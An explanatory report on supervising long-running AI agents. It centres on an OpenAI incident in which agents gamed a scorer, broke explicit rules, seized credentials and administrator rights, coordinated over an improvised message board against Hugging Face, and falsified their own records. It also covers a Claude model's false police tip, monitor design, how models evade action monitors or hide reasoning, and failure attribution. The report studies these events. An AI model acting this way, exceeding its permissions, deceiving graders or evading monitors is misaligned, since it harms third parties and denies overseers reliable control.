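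Agents clearly turned to the board because they were stuck. It is harder to say whether it mattered that the tasks were impossible or only that they took so long, because an agent that cannot finish keeps searching until its budget runs out.

The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they knew that the instructions prohibited their methods. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

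| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| A broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

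Some agents questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

OpenAI's chapter on lessons for alignment traces some of this behaviour to training. In one training task, the agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, it had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and again received a reward. This kind of probing became more common over part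 of one training run that contributed to the research model.

The social media task is a real example of the accidentally impossible training tasks described earlier. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

Training also encouraged the cooperation. OpenAI teaches its models to share work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this too. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The research model was also in training during the weeks when the earlier message board was in use.

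The role of persistence is harder to isolate. OpenAI found that the longer it allowed agents to work, the more likely they were to join the message board. Agents may become more willing to break rules as a run goes on, but a longer run also gives them more chances to find the board, so the same pattern would appear even if their willingness never changed.

Agents did not need special training for persistence to join the attack either, since about 5% of those involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no such training. That share doesn't measure how prone Sol was to join, because it also depends on how many Sol agents OpenAI launched. Persistence still matters, even if it only gives agents more time, because an agent that gives up after an hour cannot take part in a four-day attack.

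OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with the scaffold and standing instructions from its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, this cut the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. The agents in July also had an explicit rule about which method to use, but they broke it, so what instructions say and how a scaffold presents them seem to matter a great deal.

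### Claude on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

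The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's account. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the form for tips, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

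The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later, and the police called the delay unacceptable. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also briefed the White House and began changing its training, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

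Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. OpenAI uses the same word for its own models. The pattern matches the earlier office experiments, in which agents took forbidden shortcuts mainly when the official procedure was blocked.

The false tip is different, because nothing was blocking the model. Its instructions were to make up a task and perform it, and they didn't exclude this one. Filling in a form takes only a few actions, so this kind of harm can happen in a short run. But an automated test that visits enough random pages will probably reach one where an invented answer matters.

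### Score-seeking or power-seeking

The Hugging Face attack is the most informative case for the dispute about power. People who expect agents to seek power can point to things these agents acquired, such as credentials, administrator rights and internet access. Such access was useful for almost any way of getting a pass, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. The agents also carried out projects that outlasted their own runs. The agent that started the message board handed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. The length of a training episode limits how far ahead the reward for one run reaches, but a project can continue as long as new agents take it over.

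Those who expect only short-term reward-seeking can point out that the agents sought this access to pass a test that would end within days. The agents mostly tried to deceive the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of the agents trying to hide from people. The main coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack when it found nothing at Hugging Face that would help it replace its target program.

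This is close to what Rohin Shah expects from RL on week-long tasks, and it resembles the behaviour of Hacker-Opus. Shah used his argument as a reason to doubt that such training leads to catastrophe, but in this case a goal only days away was enough to motivate an attack on another company.

The cooperation is hard to explain under either account. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agreed to end its run early even though it still had a very large budget. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing, so it had little to lose. The agent that first proposed setting traps to learn about the scorer deleted its own trap minutes before submitting, because the trap might have made it fail. Both decisions are consistent with an agent that cares about its own score.

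Other agents helped when they had nothing to gain, and some described this as altruistic. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have helped. Their training plausibly explains this behavior. OpenAI had taught these models that working with other agents gets better results, and they may have treated messages on the board as instructions. If so, the agents did not cooperate as part of a plan to gain power. Cooperating still let them do things that a single agent probably could not have done.

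Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment in a personal capacity. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which she imagines starting inside an AI company. She expects that, within about six months of August 2026, leading agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside a company without its knowledge or control. She thinks the July agents were not trying hard to be stealthy, but could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on fooling people instead of a scorer. She also doubts that later incidents will give such a clear warning.

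One reader of her assessment suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it. OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

The simpler explanation fits the agents' recorded reasoning better than a drive for power does. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because the instrumental convergence thesis does not require such a drive. Cotra's claim of "more than half" is harder to evaluate, because it compares incidents by their scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and there is no agreed way to measure the remaining distance. The agents also did not show the abilities and goals they would need to stay hidden from people for months.

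The July attack was exceptional in scale, but similar behaviour occurred in other incidents. OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since May. How often such behaviour occurs depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In all four, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation, so Claude had less reason than the July agents to think that its targets were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a higher rate when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and no cyber safeguards. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people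 or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

The two accounts differ most on what the agents would have done if they had known that nobody would check their transcripts. The agents had the answer to every task within hours. An agent that cared only about its score would have submitted the answer, which ends the run. An agent that had come to value its access for later use might have held the answer back to keep running. The July agents thought a simple submission would fail, so they never faced this choice.

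## Watching a long run while it happens

In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before anyone at the company connected them with the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who had read and understood the messages as they appeared could have stopped the agents days earlier. No person can read that much in time, so developers increasingly use monitors, which are usually other AI models that review an agent's work and raise an alarm. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), companies, outside organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, testing and ordinary use.

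### Why approving single actions fails

Many safety controls treat each action separately, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action.

On a long run, harm can come from a combination of actions that each look acceptable. Suppose the shop's agent copies the customer table to a test server to reproduce the fault in the sales report. An hour later, it opens the test server to the internet so an outside diagnostic service can reach it. A reviewer who sees one request at a time could reasonably approve both, and the customers' details would then be public. OpenAI drew the same lesson from the agent that got a blocked credential past a scanner.

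Reviewers also get tired. Checking 10,000 actions at ten seconds each takes almost 28 hours, and nearly every action will be harmless, so people start to approve actions without reading them. This is called approval fatigue. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent.

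An automatic monitor doesn't tire, but its mistakes add up over a long run. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, it raises one false alarm in every ten runs of 100 actions, which most users would tolerate. In a run of 10,000 actions, it raises ten. If that run also contains one harmful action, and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it, about one alarm in twelve is real. If only one such run in 100 contains a harmful action, people have to investigate about 1,100 false alarms for each real one. Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through.

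### Monitoring the whole run

The monitor that OpenAI described in July 2026 reads the whole trajectory as it grows. It looks for signs that the agent is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary, and it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then inspects the record and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

Reading the whole run helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one run in 1,000 is heading for a serious violation, and a certain kind of odd step is twice as likely in such a run as in an ordinary one. After one odd step, the chance of a violation is 0.2%, which is too low to justify stopping the work. After ten independent odd steps, the odds of a violation are 2^10 = 1,024 times what they were at the start, and the chance is about 50%, but a monitor that judged each step separately would still estimate 0.2%.

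A monitor that rereads the full record after every action has to process about 50 million actions' worth of text in a run of 10,000 actions. Rereading after every 100 actions cuts this to about 500,000, but the agent can then take up to 100 actions before the monitor sees any of them. The monitor would still review the record 100 times, so if 1% of reviews produce a false alarm, there will be one per run on average. A very long record also exceeds the monitor's context window, so the monitor has to rely on summaries, which can omit instructions just as the agent's summaries can.

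OpenAI tested its new safeguards by rerunning the model in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. In one missed case, the agent started a second coding session with the approval checks switched off, though the job didn't require this. In another, without good reason, it logged in to its user's other machines and tried to log in to colleagues' machines. In a third, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end. The command timed out, so luck may partly explain the low severity of that case.

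The monitor's accuracy remains largely unknown after this test, because OpenAI gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so catching them again is weak evidence that the monitor would catch failures nobody has seen yet. The test also used environments where the model had gone wrong, which are unsuitable for measuring false alarms in ordinary work. OpenAI adds that a rerun may not reproduce the misaligned action, because the model behaves with some randomness and the reconstruction is imperfect. False alarms seem to have been a problem in practice, since OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that the company has since been tuning the system to interrupt people less often.

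### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor that sees only actions has to guess why the agent took them. If the shop's agent opens the test server to the internet, its written reasoning may show whether it did so to give the diagnostic service access or to get around a blocked login. Only the second is a reason to stop the agent immediately. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading this reasoning, also called the chain of thought, can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

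The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of bad cases caught × share of good cases left alone

A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Scores tended to rise as the agents wrote longer reasoning, which is encouraging for long tasks. However, the measure gives equal weight to missed bad cases and false alarms, which don't matter equally in a long run. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones scores 0.81, as does one that catches 81% and never raises a false alarm. Over 10,000 harmless actions, the first would raise 1,000 false alarms and the second none.

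*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode without intervention.

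By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured some of that erosion. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gives the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

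Monitoring an agent's written reasoning works best when the agent has to write down its thinking to do the task. AISI tested how much models can work out without doing so by giving them mathematics problems to solve without showing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An agent can therefore work out more than before without leaving anything for a monitor to read, though an attack that lasts days and has to respond to unexpected results probably needs much more thought than this.

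Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but they still found this hard over tens of thousands of words. The longer the reasoning, the more likely a monitor is to see the subject mentioned. For example, if an agent has a 5% chance of mentioning it in each thousand words, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 50,000. AISI tested whether models can leave a subject out on request, and has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

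In a separate experiment, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These results show that models are getting better at evading a monitor that sees only actions, but not that they are becoming more inclined to do so.

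Models may also behave differently when they expect to be watched. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was present, so telling agents about a monitor can reduce the evidence the monitor receives.

The developers' own results support this. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. This seems true of Astra, which makes its clean result on OpenAI's planted-target test less reassuring.

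Reading the reasoning still works in some serious cases. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, and that their reasoning was transparent when they did. METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. This is reassuring about the attempts that people found, but an attempt that left no trace in the reasoning would have been harder to find. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

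### How people supervise agents in practice

When a monitor pauses a run, a person still has to decide what happens next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents built on Claude, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

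Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop checking every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but they could have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more corrections, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

In 32% of interruptions, people wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically that the agent had exceeded its authority, so the interruption rate is weak evidence that people would notice if it did.

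Most of this evidence also comes from short runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 45 minutes in January, up from 25 in the autumn. A person could watch nearly all of these turns from start to finish, but could not watch an agent that way for a week.

People seem to supervise agents less as tasks get harder. Across the wider range of agents that use Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

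Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It argues that rules should instead focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from fewer mandatory approvals, but the number of actions in a long run supports its conclusion.

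According to Passi and Singh, a person overseeing an agent has to know what it can and cannot do, see enough of its work, have real control over it, and be able to step in early enough. In the systems they studied, developers mostly provided ways to intervene and neglected the knowledge and visibility people need to decide when to use them. This was partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

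Showing people everything doesn't solve this. In one experiment that Passi and Singh cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. Someone supervising a live run would have to read at that pace while new messages kept arriving.

Passi and Singh also did fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer passed the test. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

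For another task, the lead researcher had a much quicker check. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging, and he looked at a graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong without reading a log. Passi and Singh recommend designing displays around a few cues of this kind. However, the graph doesn't reveal some errors, such as the one-frame shift in every label that can occur when the agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

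These cases show why supervision is difficult, but not how often it fails. They come from one laboratory, which examined the agents' records afterwards instead of watching continuously. They still support Passi and Singh's objection to making the user solely responsible. A user without the time, expertise or authority to stop an agent can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that others were better placed to prevent. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share that responsibility.

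### Requiring people to understand what they approve

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed requiring human approval only for consequential actions, such as making a large payment or firing someone, but making that approval much more demanding. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, rather than just click "OK", so the AI might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

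Whether this scales depends mainly on how many actions count as consequential. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The table applies that share and three others to a run of 10,000 actions, assuming each explanation and quiz takes ten minutes.

| Share of actions needing approval | Approvals per run | Human time per run |
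|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,667 hours |
| 0.8% | 80 | 13 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10 minutes |

At one action per minute, the run lasts about a week. At the 0.8% rate, one person working 40 hours that week could supervise three agents. If the agent works ten times faster, it finishes its work in 17 hours but still needs 13 hours of someone's attention. The proposal is practical for a few decisions per run, but at 0.8% it would remove much of the benefit of a fast agent.

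Whether an action can be undone is only a rough guide to how much it matters. A routine email can't be unsent but rarely matters much, while a series of small, reversible changes can add up to a major decision. If the agent asked for approval of its whole plan, one explanation could cover 80 similar emails, and the person approving it would see where the small changes were leading. But agents revise their plans as they work, and someone would have to decide when a change was large enough to need another explanation.

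A quiz also tests only whether the person understood the explanation, which may be false. If the shop's agent has wrongly blamed the database for the empty report, the owner can learn this mistaken diagnosis, pass the quiz and approve a harmful repair. An independent monitor or a second expert could check the facts, but this would take extra resources.

In Schulman's version, the AI enforces the limit on itself. He is mainly concerned with a future in which AI systems broadly do what people intend, but companies and governments hand them more and more decisions because the systems work faster. Current agents are less dependable. The July agents broke an explicit rule about how to solve their task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently did not treat a tip to the police as needing permission. For such agents, the surrounding software would have to hold back a payment or message until someone approved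 it. With fixed stopping points, oversight would also not depend on the agent recognising an important decision.

Schulman thinks people could start with existing assistants, which should already ask before spending a user's money or giving a password to another site. He expects strong pressure to drop this requirement because it slows work down. He considers regulation a more serious problem, because groups whose jobs are at risk could lobby to reserve more and more decisions for people. He says New York subway trains, for example, still have conductors because their union lobbied to keep them.

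## Finding the cause of a failure afterwards

When an agent fails despite supervision, someone has to find out why before they can prevent a repeat. Suppose the shop's agent works on the sales report for two days and the report still comes out empty. The owner needs to know which action first caused the problem, whether the fault lay in the model, the instructions, the tools or the environment, and whether it would happen again. Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution".

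*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely used definition of a decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions so that they are correct too, would have turned failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

Taken literally, this definition is too broad. If all the later actions are correct as well, even a typo that the agent fixed a minute later would qualify. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the earliest error that contributed to the failure and was still uncorrected at the end.

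A failure may also have a cause outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to rule out the grader and the environment first, since a check can crash or time out and a faulty sandbox can make a correct action fail. A developer who skips this step may retrain a model because of a broken test.

A single log can't show whether a failure would recur. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether failures recurred when small models handled refunds and stock in a simulated back office. Of 124 clear failures, 78 happened again in at least one of two fresh attempts. Only 62, half of the total, also recurred in at least four of five restarts from just before the agent's first irreversible action. A stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, failed repeatedly on only three of 210 attempts, and it usually succeeded when restarted on those three. Failures may therefore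 become rarer but harder to reproduce as agents improve.

### Why length hides the cause

In one travel-planning run from *LongRCA Bench*, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected an arithmetic error elsewhere in the budget but not the hotel price, and the plan failed. The benchmark contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. The original error occurred a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and in 28% of runs it occurred more than 100 steps before the end.

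Long runs also contain more errors that turn out not to matter. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or nearly eight per run. Only one error in each run was critical, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others. An investigator who stops at the first visible mistake will often blame the wrong one.

Some failures have no single step that clearly caused them. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed customer-service runs and could confirm an action that had put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. Their test is strict, because it would not count a wrong diagnosis that led the agent to give up.

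The log may also lack the evidence needed to identify the cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in an earlier collection, because the logs contained what the agents wrote but not what they had received. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that using full records improved attribution by up to 76.5%.

### How well AI models locate errors

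That earlier collection is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues built from 184 failures of systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The researchers then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, look for the error by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found the right step in close to 0% of cases.

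*LongRCA Bench* extends the test to much longer logs. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step with each of three methods. ECHO combines summaries with votes from several AI analysts. RCTA, the researchers' method, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps and checks whether each error was already in the agent's instructions.

| Steps in the log | Whole log at once | ECHO | RCTA |
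|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

All three methods do worse on logs longer than 63 steps, but RCTA shows no further decline after that. The groups also contain different kinds of tasks, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. Task type also varies with length in *TRAJDEBUG*, where seven models found 42–53% of critical errors in customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, but only 7–17% in coding runs averaging 120. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) offers a somewhat cleaner comparison because it looks at the longest quarter of runs within each of its datasets, where accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower.

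Changing the method raised accuracy more than changing the model did. On a 200-run subset of *LongRCA Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17% of the errors when it read the whole log at once, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 7.5%. With RCTA, GPT-5.6 Sol found 30% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 27%.

These scores measure agreement with human labels, and people often disagree. When two annotators independently labelled the same *LongRCA Bench* run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the differences, but a model can still lose points for naming another reasonable step.

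Labels can also make the task too easy. A rule that always picks the last step was right 67–96% of the time in the benchmark data that Naagarajan and Streif tested. It did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. It would also do badly on *LongRCA Bench*, where the errors usually come much earlier.

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the failures themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Researchers made each one by inserting one error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the cause is known. But the errors were inserted and the runs average only 7.5 steps, so they provide little evidence about how well a method would find an error that the agent made by itself two days earlier.

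### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning

A diagnosis is more convincing if acting on it changes the outcome. For 62 repeatable failures averaging 66 steps, Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to name a step and a replacement action. They restored the simulated back office to its state just before that step, made the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They then repeated this with the agent's original action and calculated

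causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The subtraction matters because agents often recover without help. Restarting from a random step with no correction led to success 27.7% of the time, and without the subtraction those successes would have been credited to the diagnosis. Grok 4.7 had the best score, 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

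This result is much more encouraging than the 24% agreement with labels, but it measures something else, because an action can rescue a run without correcting the original mistake. If the shop's agent lost a day to a wrong diagnosis, an action that repairs the login on the second day would score well without explaining the delay. Being good at diagnosing failures also doesn't guarantee being good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it reviewed finished failures, but 30.6 when it had to intervene during the same runs.

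Rerunning also requires restoring everything that affected the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model to exclude the model's randomness. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

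The copies always matched each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final result in this experiment, and nobody has measured how much they would matter if a language model were choosing the actions.

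Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard under which anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should change only that part, continue from the same state, and report how closely an unchanged restart matches the original. To test whether the shop's agent failed because it had written "the database is fine" in its notes, an investigator would delete the note and let the agent continue. But if the agent had already altered the database because of the note, the damage would remain, and the investigator would have to restart from before the agent wrote the note.

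Companies that pay for access to a model often can't reproduce its output exactly, so they have to compare success rates over many reruns. If a correction raises the success rate from 50% to 75%, an investigator needs nearly 60 reruns with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

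Wijk and colleagues' investigation of OpenAI's July incident shows what investigators can still do when nobody can rerun the events. The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 240 words a minute full-time would need about 34 years to read them all.

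The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and estimated the time of each action, which the transcripts did not record. To check for missing data, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. This covers the participants well, but of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, the transcripts came from those that had used the board or showed signs of the attack. The transcripts therefore can't show how the participants differed from the agents that stayed out.

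Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two datasets. One described a malicious code change without making clear that it was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they found no case of it lying. It would have been a useful check to use an unrelated model as well.

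The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of the record. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". All the changes the investigators found were this easy to spot, but their automated search missed some known cases, and subtler changes would have been harder to find. A record kept out of the agents' reach would be better evidence than one they could change, however carefully investigators read it.

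The investigation could establish what the agents did, and often the reasons they wrote down, but not why training had produced agents that would do it. The agreed scope excluded that question, along with how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and whether the agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances.

### Independent root-cause investigations

Shortly before the investigation began, METR had called for a more ambitious process in which companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The table compares the access it asked for with what Wijk and colleagues had.

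| Access METR asked for | Access in the August investigation |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
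| Ablations | Outside the agreed questions |

An ablation reruns training with part of the data removed and measures how the resulting model changes. The training tasks that rewarded OpenAI's agents for getting around restrictions are a plausible cause of the attack. To test this, researchers could train one model with those tasks and another without them, then give both the same impossible problems. Until someone does so, the link is untested, like a cause inferred from reading a log. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

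Critics of the August investigation objected that OpenAI had set its terms. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the seven questions and could remove any non-public information. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But they acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced their judgment calls during editing. Some critics want the law to require a neutral body to investigate serious incidents, with the same access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes.

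The criticism gives little reason to doubt the account of the attack, which includes many details that embarrass OpenAI. It applies more strongly to the causes, because the company decided whether outsiders could examine them.

### What shorter runs would make easier

Stopping agents sooner would make reruns much shorter. The 120 reruns in the earlier example would take 120 hours of agent time for a one-hour run, but more than two years for a week-long one. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but use the same amount of agent time. If someone also checked the work at each stop, an investigator could start from the last state known to be sound and would have fewer actions to consider.

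This depends on the check finding the error. If the shop's agent misreads the time zone and the owner approves a plausible report, the mistake carries over into the next run, and the investigator has to piece together several logs. The July agents caused a similar problem by handing their notes and projects to others. Dividing 10,000 actions into 100 runs doesn't reduce the amount to read, and it may scatter the evidence.

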